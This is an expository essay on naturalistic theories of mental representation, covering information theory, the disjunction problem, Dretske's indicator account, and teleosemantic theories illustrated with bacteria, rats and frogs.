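# How internal states come to carry meaning: information, function, goals and decoupling

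## Internal states, correlation and the problem of error

Psychologists, neuroscientists and biologists often explain what an animal does by pointing to something inside it that stands for something outside it. When a rat returns to a place where it found food, part of the explanation is that certain cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, represent where the rat is. Philosophers call this relation representation, aboutness or intentionality. They want to explain it without assuming someone who interprets the cells, because the interpreter's own thoughts would need the same explanation.

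The cells' firing correlates with the rat being in a particular place, as smoke correlates with fire. That correlation is the obvious starting point for explaining what the firing is about, but it isn't enough, because the firing also correlates with many other things and nobody thinks it is about all of them.

An *internal state* is a condition of some part of a system, such as the firing rate of a neuron, the concentration of a molecule in a bacterium, or the angle of a lever in a machine. An *environmental variable* is something outside that part which can vary, such as the location of food or the speed of an engine. The *controller* is the part of the system that uses internal states to steer behaviour or to hold some quantity near a value. In the rat, the controller is the circuitry that turns the firing of those cells into a direction of travel.

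The *content* of an internal state is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is correct and when it is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses an example to distinguish a state from its content. Someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The viewer's neural state is directed at the paper, but its content is *cat*. The paper is not a cat, so the state misrepresents it. Without the content, there would be only a brain, some paper and a causal process between them, and no error.

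Misrepresentation helps explain behavior. If the rat's cells misrepresent where it is, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that this is odd, because correctness depends on facts outside the animal, and these seem to make no difference to how one neuron acts on the next. A theory of content has to explain where this extra property of correctness comes from.

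### How much one thing tells about another

The weakest notion of correlation requires only a change in probability. On Shea's definition, one thing being in state F carries correlational information about another being in state G whenever P(G | F) differs from P(G). This definition does not measure how strong the correlation is. Claude Shannon supplied a measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), while working out how much a noisy channel can transmit. The measure, now called *mutual information*, is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

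I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X before observing Y, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If X has two possible values, with probabilities p and 1 − p, then H(X) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). This is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a coin that always lands heads.

A hypothetical animal hunts in shallow water using a single light-sensitive cell, which is either active or quiet. The cell is active 90% of the time when there is a shadow and quiet 90% of the time when there is not. The presence of a shadow in turn matches the presence of prey 90% of the time. The exceptions are prey that cast no shadow and shadows that come from drifting leaves. We assume that a shadow is as likely to be present as absent, that the same is true of prey, and that the errors at the two steps are independent.

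Before looking at the cell, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the shadow. Afterwards the odds are 90 to 10, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. So the cell carries about 0.53 bits of information about the shadow. The cell matches the prey when both steps go right or both go wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. That leaves about 0.68 bits of uncertainty, so the cell carries about 0.32 bits of information about the prey.

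A 90% match yields barely half a bit, which may look strange, but Shannon's example of a noisy line shows why. The line carries 1000 binary symbols a second and garbles one in a hundred. Its rate is 919 bits per second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the errors, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. If the output had nothing to do with the input, half the symbols would still arrive correctly by luck, but the rate would be zero.

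Choosing the strongest correlation therefore favors the shadow over the prey. This would be true whatever the numbers were, because as long as prey affect the cell only through shadows, the cell cannot carry more information about prey than about shadows (information theorists call this the data-processing inequality). The light falling on the cell's own surface will usually correlate with the cell's state even more strongly than the shadow does. Shea notes that a neural state generally correlates most strongly with other neural states, namely its immediate causes and effects. Similarly, a belief that there is milk in the fridge is better evidence that the believer has been thinking about food than that there is any milk.

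A biologist would like to be able to say that the cell is about prey, since an animal cannot eat shadows. That claim may be wrong, but the correlation figures alone should not settle the question.

### What correlation leaves out

Shannon's theory does not try to explain meaning, so none of this is a fault in it. Shannon granted that messages often refer to things but set this aside because the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". The engineer needs to know only which of the possible messages the sender chose. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, Weaver concluded that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. He also thought that the engineering might still bear on questions of meaning, and many people have since tried to apply it to them. For instance, in *Semantic information,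 autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) reserve the term "semantic information" for correlations that help a system go on existing.

Mutual information differs from representation in being symmetric. Shannon's formula gives the same result with X and Y exchanged, so the shadow carries 0.53 bits about the cell, and the cell carries 0.53 bits about the shadow. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, observes that one can learn about the weather from a barometer and also about the barometer from the weather, since the barometer is likely to be low in a storm. Yet the weather does not represent the barometer. Requiring that the thing represented be a *cause* of the state deals with this problem fairly well, and most theories that begin from correlation add some such requirement.

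Causation does much less to narrow down what a state could represent. Prey, shadow and light on the cell's surface all lie on a single causal chain, and a state can be sensitive to several chains at once. Fodor's example is a coin in a pocket. Its diameter varies with the air temperature when the wearer's body temperature is fixed, and with the body temperature when the air temperature is fixed. Nothing about the coin makes one of these temperatures the thing it represents and the other interference. There is no such doubt about a thermometer, but only because people made it to measure one thing in particular.

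Neuroscientists avoid the difficulty by listing beforehand the things a neural state might represent. As Shea describes the practice, they look for neurons whose firing correlates with edges at some spot in the visual field, or for brain regions whose activity correlates with a task, and they treat a stronger correlation as better evidence of what the brain represents. This is sensible, but the experimenter has already limited the list mostly to things in the outside world, and usually to things that might matter to what the animal is doing. The list leaves out the activity of neighbouring neurons, which would often have the strongest correlation.

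Correlations also cannot be mistaken. Suppose a leaf drifts over and the cell becomes active. If the content is *prey*, the state is mistaken. But the correlation has not failed, since this is just one of the cases that make the match 82% instead of 100%. Correlations can be more or less reliable, Fodor writes, but "there is no sense to the notion of a miscorrelation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes a related point about natural signs. If Colleen's spots mean measles in the way that smoke means fire, then Colleen has measles, whereas somebody who says "Colleen currently has measles" may be wrong. Thoughts can be wrong too, and it remains to be explained how anything built out of correlations could be.

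### The disjunction problem

Fodor argued that we can't explain error by saying that the cell represents whatever normally makes it active and that activity with any other cause is an error. His objection is known as the disjunction problem. Leaves also make the cell active, so if causing a state is enough to make something part of its content, the content is *prey or leaf* rather than *prey*, and the state is correct when a leaf causes it. The same reasoning applies to every other cause, including random discharge in the cell itself, so the state is never wrong.

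In the example of the hunting animal, the numbers support the longer description. Suppose that every shadow without prey comes from a leaf, and that a leaf counts as present only on those occasions. Out of 200 occasions, the cell is active on about 100: 82 with prey, 9 with a leaf and 9 with neither.

| Candidate content | Chance it is present, given an active cell | Chance the cell is active, given that it is present | Mutual information |
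|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 90% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Prey | 82% | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| Leaf | 9% | 90% | 0.03 bits |
| Prey or leaf | 91% | 83% | 0.42 bits |

*Prey or leaf* scores higher than *prey* in every column. A rule that chooses whatever is most probable given the state will always favour disjunctions, because adding "or something else" can never lower a probability. A rule that chooses whatever makes the state most probable avoids this problem, but it favours *leaf* over *prey*, because every leaf in the example casts a shadow and some prey do not.

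One proposed solution is to fix the content during a period of learning. Fred Dretske, whose 1981 book based a theory of content on information, proposed that a state acquires its content while a teacher makes sure that only the right things set it off. If anything else sets it off later, that is an error. Fodor replies that a leaf would also have set the state off if one had turned up during training, so training established a correlation with *prey or leaf* all along. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the response, but then the teacher's intentions fix the content, and intentions are among the things the theory was supposed to explain.

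Counting only what causes a state in good conditions leads to a similar problem. Suppose that in good light and at close range, only dogs produce a certain state. The state might mean *dog*, but it might equally mean *dog in good light at close range*, and it is unclear why it should still mean *dog* at dusk, when foxes produce it too.

Usher (2001), in *A statistical referential theory of content*, instead compares the possible causes of a state. The state represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information, whatever actually caused it on this occasion. This allows for error, because a fox can set off a state that dogs set off more reliably. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object that it allows for too little error. They use the example of the dronefly, a harmless insect that predators avoid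 because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose each insect sets off the predator's warning state 60% of the time, and there are 60 droneflies for every 40 bees. In 100 encounters, droneflies set off the state 36 times and bees 24 times, and a bee is no more likely than a dronefly to set it off. Yet unless the state is about bees, or something dangerous like them, it is a mystery why the predator passes up harmless food. Artiga and Sebastián also object that the theory makes content depend on how common things are, so killing enough bees could change what a predator's state represents. That objection seems right, and it is hard to see how a purely statistical theory could avoid it entirely.

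In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober test eight basic theories on which content depends only on probabilities among a state and its possible causes, along with 240 hybrids of these theories. In the hunting animal's case, a theory passes the first test if it can assign the content *prey* rather than *prey or leaf*, and the second if it can assign *prey* rather than the nearer cause, the shadow. Some theories pass one test or the other, but none passes both. This does not rule out every possible formula, but it is a good reason to look for an ingredient that is not a probability.

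Theories differ on which of the cell's correlations determines what it represents. One answer is based on function. Perhaps natural selection or learning gave the cell the function of detecting prey, much as an instrument maker gives a thermometer the function of measuring temperature. Theories that explain content by functions of this kind are known as teleosemantics. Other answers appeal to what the animal is trying to bring about, or to which distinctions change its chances of success.

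Another question is whether the cell represents anything at all. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) distinguishes the question of what content a representation has from what makes something a representation, though Shea thinks the two need a joint answer. *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality* (de Souza Filho) gives the example of a paramecium, a single-celled organism that has an internal state that makes it swim away from light. Does that state represent the light or only register it? Much the same question applies to the hunting animal's cell. When a shadow falls, the cell becomes active and the animal lunges, and an engineer could describe the whole loop without mentioning content. Being a working part of such a controller may be enough for a state to represent. Or the state may have to be separable from ongoing control in some way, by occurring when its object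 is absent, by not being tied to one fixed response, or by being available outside the controller.

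## Dretske's account: an indicator recruited to guide movement

Fred Dretske worked on the problem of error through most of the 1980s and changed his account twice. In the last version, from *Explaining Behavior* (1988), an internal state represents something if learning put the state in control of a movement because the state reliably indicated that thing.

### The 1981 definition

Dretske began with a much stricter notion of information than Shannon's. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), which he condensed in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal r carries the information that s is F when

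P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is some object or situation, F is a property it may have, and k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank only if, given the reading, it is certain that there is some. The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in but not about the neighbor's room, even if that room happens to be at 72°F too, because the reading does not depend on the temperature there.

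By this standard, the hunting animal's light-sensitive cell carries no information about prey, or even about shadows, since its activity matches prey only 82% of the time and shadows only 90%. Dretske had three reasons for being so strict. First, if the cell's activity carries the information that there is a shadow, and the shadow carries the information that there is prey, then the activity ought to carry the information that there is prey. He called this the xerox principle, because a perfect copy of a perfect copy keeps everything in the original. With the bar at 90%, the principle fails for the hunting animal, because each link in the chain meets the bar but the cell's activity still matches prey only 82% of the time. Second, a signal could make F 91% likely and G 91% likely while leaving the chance of both below 90%, and it would then carry each piece of information but not the two together.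 Third, Dretske wanted information to be enough for knowledge, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

This definition implies that information is never false. If there is no prey, nothing can carry the information that there is. Dretske accepted this, and compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so the content of a belief can't simply be the information it carries.

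In 1981, Dretske tried to explain misrepresentation by separating a type of state from its instances. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry information about water, and it still means water where a careless mapmaker has printed it over dry land. Teaching was supposed to give a state in a child's head its meaning in the same way, so that if an airplane triggers a state trained on birds, the child has misrepresented the airplane as a bird.

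Fodor's objection to training periods still applies, since the airplane would have set off the state during training too. Dretske answered a related worry, that a child who learns to recognize water might have a state about oxygen instead, because all water contains oxygen. He replied that the child can be tested with rust or air, which also contain oxygen, and will not respond to them as water. This reply does not help with the bird state, because the same kind of test shows that the child does respond to airplanes.

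### Bacteria with built-in magnets

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state means what it has the *function* of indicating, where "indicating" means carrying information in the strict sense. A faulty doorbell that rings by itself does not indicate that anyone is at the door. As Feser (2010) explains in a blog post on the argument, we still take the ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because indicating this is the bell's function. People give doorbells their function, but Dretske needed functions that do not depend on anyone's intentions. He looked for them in biological needs, and his test case was a group of bacteria that navigate by magnetism.

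These bacteria contain magnetosomes, which Hussain describes as membrane-wrapped crystals of magnetic material, mostly magnetite or greigite. The crystals work as a compass needle that lines up the whole cell with the earth's magnetic field. Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains that the field lines are inclined, so a cell that swims along them can reach the mud at the bottom. *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), reports that the bacteria generally swim north in the northern hemisphere and south in the southern, which in both places takes them down towards the oxygen level they prefer.

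A northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere would therefore keep swimming north, and so upwards, into oxygen-rich water that may kill it. A bar magnet held near the bacteria can also lead them upwards in their own hemisphere. This seems to be an example of what Dretske was looking for, "nature's way of making a mistake", but whether it is one depends on what the magnetosomes have the function of indicating.

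| Supposed function of the magnetosomes: to indicate | Bar magnet leads the cell upwards | Cell moves to the other hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| The direction of the local magnetic field | No mistake | No mistake |
| The earth's magnetic north | Mistake | No mistake |
| The direction of oxygen-poor water | Mistake | Mistake |

Dretske conceded that he couldn't choose between these. Magnetosomes helped the ancestors of these bacteria by lining up with the local magnetic field, which led them to oxygen-poor water. If an organism can detect a distant thing only through a nearer one, selection for indicating the distant thing is also selection for indicating the nearer one. Someone who prefers the nearer content can say that the relocated bacterium's magnetosomes are working perfectly and that the only problem is which ocean it is in.

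The real bacteria are a little more complicated than the example. They swim north in response to high oxygen, according to WHOI, and Hussain adds that they reverse when oxygen falls too low. So they respond to oxygen by some other means, and the magnetosomes supply only a direction. If anything, this favors a nearer content for the magnetosomes. (WHOI also describes a bacterium from New England that swims south, so not every species follows the rule about hemispheres.)

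The problem also arises for people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so we can't avoid it just by accepting that bacteria represent nothing. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object, not the light coming from it. Otherwise they wouldn't try to sit on the chair. Giving the bacteria a second way to find the mud doesn't solve the problem. If they could also find it by its darkness, their state might have the function of indicating *magnetic north or dim light*.

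Dretske's solution was to require that the animal be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Suppose the hunting animal learns to lunge at ripples as well as shadows, then at a smell, and could keep adding signs. There is then no fixed list of nearby signs for its state to be about, and the prey is what all the signs have in common. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that learning stops at death, so every animal ends up with a complete list. Dretske could count the ways the animal might have learned, but it is odd to make the content of a state depend on learning that never took place. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that appealing to learning does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

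The requirement also implies that innate states have no content, which would rule out a good deal of ordinary perception. In 1988 Dretske conceded that a state can have content without learning, but he kept learning as a condition for content to *explain* what an animal does. This makes some sense, because genes build a newborn's circuits before its own states have indicated anything, so what those states indicate can hardly be the reason for the wiring. But the concession brings back the problem of the magnetosomes, because something must still make an innate state about the distant thing and not the nearer one.

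### How indicating is supposed to explain behavior

In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984), Dretske argued that an internal state counts as cognitive only if it helps to control behavior, and does so because of what it represents. The second condition matters because a representation can have effects that don't depend on what it represents. For example, he could use a picture of a black horse to cover a hole in his wall, but a picture of a white cow would do just as well.

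Dretske's 1988 argument is meant to show how this is possible. Stich (1990) sets it out in *Building Belief* using the example of a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a bar that delivers food if the rat presses it while a light is on. Let F be the light being on, C the rat's brain state when it sees the light, and M the movement of pressing the bar.

1. C indicates F.
2. Training makes C a cause of M *because* C indicates F. Before the training, C had no connection with bar pressing. The connection formed because pressing brought food when the light was on.
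3. C thereby acquires the function of indicating F, and so represents F.
4. The rat's behavior is not the movement M by itself, but the process of C's causing M.
5. So the fact that C indicates F helps to explain the rat's behavior.

Dretske's account connects training to behavior by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When the light comes on and the rat presses the bar, the light is the *triggering cause*, which sets off the process. The earlier training is the *structuring cause*, which explains why the process ends in the rat pressing the bar rather than washing its face. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with a thermostat. A fall in temperature triggers the heater, but someone's earlier wiring explains why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine.

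If Dretske is right, neuroscience and psychology explain different things about the same behavior. A neuroscientist can trace every step from the rat's eye to its paw without explaining why those steps are connected in that order. Dretske's explanation is that a state inside the rat was recruited to move the paw because it indicated the light.

### Does an indicator have to be perfect?

Dretske's argument starts from the claim that C indicates F. Ludwig notes that in 1988 Dretske still took this to require that the probability of F given C be 1. The obvious objection is that hardly any state in an animal's head is that reliable.

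Dretske had replied to this in 1983. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken or break, but engineers hold its condition fixed when they work out what voltage the needle's position indicates. Dretske called such fixed circumstances *channel conditions*, and the probability has to be 1 only while they hold. If no circumstances could be held fixed, nothing would carry information, just as no refrigerator would be empty if air molecules counted as contents.

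This reply works well for voltmeters but is less convincing for animals. The exceptions, such as leaves drifting over a hunting animal, are often part of an animal's normal surroundings, unlike a broken spring. Stich makes the point with monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and viceroys, which look like monarchs but lack their poison. A bird that has learned to avoid monarchs has a state that indicates monarchs if there are no viceroys around, but only *monarch or viceroy* if both are common. Now imagine a region where viceroys are plentiful at one end and gradually thin out to none at the other. There is no clear boundary where what the state indicates changes, so when a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, we cannot say whether it has made a mistake. One could treat the absence of viceroys as a channel condition, but then the content of the bird's state would depend on a choice of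 channel conditions that Dretske himself admitted is partly arbitrary or pragmatic.

Strict indication also makes it hard to explain how learning could begin. If C must be a perfect sign of F throughout training, no errors can occur until training ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Fodor doubted error-free training happens often enough, given how easily errors occur afterwards.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued in *Probability and information* that requiring a probability of 1 was a mistake, but that it didn't ruin Dretske's general plan. That seems right, since learning can make use of imperfect signs. Suppose a catch gives the hunting animal 5 units of food and every lunge uses up 1. When the cell is active, there is an 82% chance of prey, so a lunge gains 0.82 × 5 − 1 = 3.1 units on average. When the cell is quiet, the chance is 18%, and a lunge loses 0.1 units on average.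 This difference is enough for learning to connect the cell to lunging, even though the cell gives the wrong signal nearly one time in five.

Most later theories of information have taken this approach. Scarantino replaces Dretske's definition with a probabilistic one, on which a signal carries information by changing the probability of something. Shea's notion of correlational information is similar. Dretske's arguments do little to undermine such theories. Two of them show that any cutoff below 1 gives strange results, but a theory that only describes how far a signal changes each probability doesn't need a cutoff. The bag of balls example shows that a probability of 94% is too low for knowledge, but an animal can do well without knowledge in that sense. The change does make information less selective, because a state now carries information about everything whose probability it alters.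 Learning or selection must therefore do even more to determine which of these things the state represents.

### Which correlation did the training use?

Stich doubts that functions can determine which of the things a state indicates is the one it represents. In his version of the Skinner box, the experimenter closes a switch that turns on the light and also closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food dispenser. The rat's state C therefore indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, that the experimenter is in the lab, that the city's power grid is working, and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich would exclude the power grid, but he has no idea how to choose among several of the others, and Dretske did not offer an analysis of functions that would settle the choice.

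Dretske's test for water and oxygen helps up to a point. If the trained rat still presses the bar when we disconnect the light from the switches and turn it on separately, C responds to the light and not to the switches. But the same test would show that C responds to light entering the rat's eyes, whether or not it comes from the bulb. If we ask instead why the training worked, the answer leads in the opposite direction, to the food, because the connection would not have formed if the light had had nothing to do with food. "Because C indicates F" can therefore be read so that F is something near, something distant, or something in between.

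The choice of content affects which states count as mistaken. Stich describes a dog whose owner, when drunk, fumbles with the door lock and beats the dog. The dog learns to hide when it hears the fumbling. Suppose the owner comes home sober one evening and fumbles because of cold hands. The dog's state is correct if it represents the sound, but mistaken if it represents a drunk owner or a coming beating.

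Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, applies Dretske's theory to the ability to tell where a sound is coming from, and defends it against the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's charge that it is circular. Others think the problem is the combination of indication and function itself. The philosopher Ruth Millikan objects that carrying information cannot be a function of an animal's visual system at all, because a correlation between a type of state and red things has to hold across the whole species, and one animal's eyes cannot make the others' eyes reliable. On her view the correlation is a by-product of the system's working properly, like the thumping of a heart. Millikan starts instead from what the mechanisms that use a state need to do their job, while Shea starts from the outcomes that a system robustly achieves, which he calls its task functions.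 Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, agrees that Dretske fails to derive representation from correlation and function, but thinks that parts of the failure point to a better theory.

### Past training and today's movement

Ludwig argues that even if we could say exactly what C indicates, and the training worked because C indicates it, the content of C still would not cause anything the rat does. C gets its function, and so comes to represent the light, by coming to control the movement. By the time it represents the light, it already causes the rat to press the bar, so representing the light cannot be why it does. C came to control the movement because it indicated the light during training, before it represented anything.

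A closely related complaint, according to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), is that Dretske explained only why states of a given type cause movements of a given type. Critics had wanted to know how a state's content makes a difference each time the state causes a movement.

Dretske's defense was that psychologists ask the second question. In his later *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he treats representational facts as structuring causes of behavior, even though biological events trigger it. He replied to Ludwig that a state's content points to whatever was causally responsible in the past. Ludwig finds this implausible, and asks why we would not just mention the past correlation directly. One answer is that we usually don't know the details. Calling a mark on someone's arm a burn identifies heat as its cause, which is useful even if the skin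 now hurts only because of its current state. But this makes content a convenient summary of the rat's history, and Dretske had hoped for more. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* tries to provide more by extending Dretske's metaphysics of behavior to the states themselves.

Ludwig also objects that beliefs are not tied to particular movements. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. Training that connects C to M explains only M. A defender of Dretske could reply that learning gives C a role in which its effects depend on the person's other states. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could build such a role, because reinforcement responds to what reaches the body, whereas the role is supposed to depend on what C indicates in the outside world. This is not much of a problem for the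 rat, whose training did connect C to a particular movement, but it is a serious one for human beliefs, which Dretske most wanted to explain. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, had similarly concluded that Dretske's analysis fits the known physiology of conditioning well but misses necessary features of mental representation in humans.

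## Selected functions and what the frog's signal says

Dretske thought that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Most later teleosemantic theories also appeal to function but use it differently, and philosophers usually compare them using the example of a frog catching insects. The frog sits still until something small and dark moves past, then shoots out its tongue. Usually it gets an insect, but it will also snap at an inedible pellet. Some state in the frog's nervous system triggers the snap. If that state represents food, the frog is wrong about the pellet, but if it represents something small, dark and moving, the frog is right and just unlucky that the pellet isn't food.

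### What makes something a function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Most of these theories explain the difference by the heart's history. Animals still have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, while the noise made no difference. A trait's *selected function* is the effect for which natural selection, learning or a similar process kept the trait. In 1991, the philosopher Karen Neander gave a stricter definition for bodily organs. On her definition, an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors pass on their genes and so caused selection to favor the genes for that organ.

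A part can therefore have a function that it cannot perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer do so. Teleosemantic theories use this difference between what a part does and what it is for to explain how a state can be wrong.

A trait's function usually depends on its recent history of selection. Penguins' flippers descend from wings, but selection stopped maintaining them for flight long ago, so flight is no longer their function. Something new can also get a function from whatever produced it. An octopus may produce a skin pattern that no octopus has had before. The mechanism that produced the pattern has the function of camouflaging the octopus, so on Millikan's view the pattern has the function of hiding the octopus against this particular background. She hopes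 to explain new thoughts in a similar way.

Even when we know why a trait was selected, it can be hard to say what its function is. Neander imagined antelopes in which a change to hemoglobin increased oxygen uptake. This let them move to higher ground, where they found richer summer pasture, grew healthier and had more young. Selection favored the change because of all these effects. The frog's detector has a similar chain of effects. It responds to small, dark, moving things, which helps the frog catch them, feed itself and reproduce.

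Fodor raised a different problem. If everything small, dark and moving in the frog's surroundings were a fly, he argued, we could equally well describe the detector's function as detecting flies or as detecting small, dark, moving things. The usual reply is that even when two properties always occur together, only one of them may have caused the selection, as with the heart's pumping and thumping. That seems right, but it does not help with the chain, because every link contributed to the selection, so each theory still needs a rule for choosing one.

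### What frogs and toads respond to

The frog became the standard example because of an experiment that Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) described in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They exposed a frog's optic nerve and recorded from single fibers. They placed an aluminum hemisphere 14 inches across in front of the eye and used a magnet behind the hemisphere to move objects over its inner surface. Earlier researchers had used small spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues also wanted to try things that a frog would eat or flee from.

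Nearly all the fibers fell into four groups. Some responded to sharp edges, moving or still, some only to moving edges, and some to a drop in light. The remaining group, which the researchers called convexity detectors, responded to small dark objects with a curved boundary. A fiber that covered about 7° of the visual field did not respond to an 8° dark square that entered edge first, but responded well if the square entered corner first. The response was largest when the object was about half as wide as the area the fiber covered, and it was stronger for jerky movement than for smooth movement.

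The researchers also waved a color photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, and the convexity detectors did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the detectors responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared. They were tempted to call these detectors "bug perceivers", and asked, "Could one better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug?"

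The recordings don't fully support that description. The fly-sized object was 1° wide, or about 3 mm at the seven inches used in the experiment. A 9 cm bird five meters away is also about 1° wide, so a fiber that responds to visual angle alone would respond the same way to both. The frogs also lay still, so the experiment does not show which cells make a frog snap. In the tectum, the part of the brain where the fibers end, Lettvin and colleagues found deeper cells whose activity looked nothing like that of the fibers. The state that philosophers argue about, which triggers the tongue, is probably in or beyond the tectum.

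The zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied the behavior itself in toads by moving dark cardboard shapes around a toad in a glass container. A hungry toad turns to keep prey in front of it, so the number of turns in a given time shows how strongly the toad treats a shape as prey. A narrow stripe moving lengthwise, as a worm does, attracted many turns, even though it was inedible. The same stripe standing on end and moving sideways attracted few or none. Its size, darkness and speed were the same in both cases, so "small, dark and moving" only roughly describes what these animals respond to. Small squares also attracted turns, but toads tried to avoid large ones.

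### Millikan: what the consumer needs

On Millikan's theory, every representation has a *producer*, the mechanism that generates it, and a *consumer*, the mechanism that uses it. Selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue.

To find the content, Millikan first asks what the consumer is for, which here is feeding the frog. She then looks at past occasions when such consumers did their job and so helped to preserve the mechanism, and asks what the state had to correspond to for them to succeed in the usual way. She calls this a Normal condition, with a capital N because it need not be what happened most often.

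Suppose that ancestral frogs snapped 100 times, at 70 edible insects and 30 bits of drifting debris. The presence of food explains why 70 snaps fed a frog and 30 did not. The presence of something small, dark and moving cannot explain this, because it was there all 100 times. The insects were of many kinds, so it did not matter whether they were flies. The signal's content is therefore *frog food here, now*, and it would be the same if only 7 of the 100 snaps had succeeded.

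This avoids two of Dretske's problems. The state never had to be a perfect sign of food. And since light from an insect does not feed a frog, there is a reason to say that the state represents the insect rather than the light. Millikan similarly says that in magnetic bacteria, the mechanisms that use the magnetosome need it to point toward less oxygen.

However, looking for whatever separates success from failure can make the content too specific. A frog gains nothing from swallowing an infected fly or from snapping while a crow stands nearby, so *uninfected food with no crow nearby* explains past successes better than *food* does. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system would have to be sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows, and that the light reaching its eye contains nothing of the kind. But if most small, dark, moving things are healthy insects,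 seeing one raises the probability of uninfected food, just as it raises the probability of food. Millikan would need a stricter notion of information to keep *food* and exclude *uninfected food*.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a more awkward case in 1992. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill toward the red of the sunrise. This happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

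Millikan accepts the result. She says that a state need not represent what causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could never think of anything as food, since nobody can see that something is nutritious. The philosopher Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Price's point may be true of the mutation's history, but the red flag is a serious problem, because the way to predict where a kimu will go next is to look for red things.

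### Papineau: what would satisfy the need

David Papineau's theory starts from desires. A desire's content is the effect for which selection or learning favored it. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. If a hungry person goes to the fridge because of some belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, since that would make the trip succeed.

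It is doubtful whether frogs have beliefs and desires, and in 1998 Papineau thought that the states of such simple creatures had no determinate content. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) extends the theory to them. One of its examples is the vervet monkey, which runs up a tree when it hears a leopard alarm, looks up at an eagle alarm and looks down at a snake alarm. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkey survive. Similarly, the frog's snap serves its need for food, so the signal is true when food is within reach.

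Papineau thus agrees with Millikan about the frog, but his word "guarantees" is too strong. Food in front of a frog does not guarantee a meal, because the tongue may miss. The philosopher John Perry pointed out that success always depends on background conditions, such as gravity, that the person acting may have no beliefs about. Adding all these conditions to the content of a belief would make it absurdly long, but without them the belief can be true and the action can still fail. Millikan's version is safer here, because it requires only that the presence of food helps explain why past snaps succeeded.

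Papineau also has to say which effect of a desire is its content. A desire for food leads to eating, then to absorbing nutrients, and perhaps eventually to having more offspring. He chooses the most immediate effect that the desire as a whole is responsible for, without going into how its parts work. This excludes the nutrients and the offspring, though critics doubt that it always leaves exactly one effect.

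New desires are a harder problem, because nobody's ancestors benefited from wanting, for example, to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. Papineau's best reply is that basic desires and beliefs give content to the concepts in them, and people can then combine those concepts in new ways. He would still have to explain in detail how this works.

### Neander: what the producer responds to

Under Neander's rule, what a state represents depends on the function of the system that produces it. A visual system can have the function of *responding* to something, which means that the thing causes the system to go into a certain state. The state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to in that way. Nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye. Ancestral frogs could not detect it either, so selection could not have favored sensitivity to it. Selection favored a response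 to a certain visible pattern, because things that looked like that were often enough good to eat. So the state represents something small, dark and moving, or whatever more exact description the experiments support.

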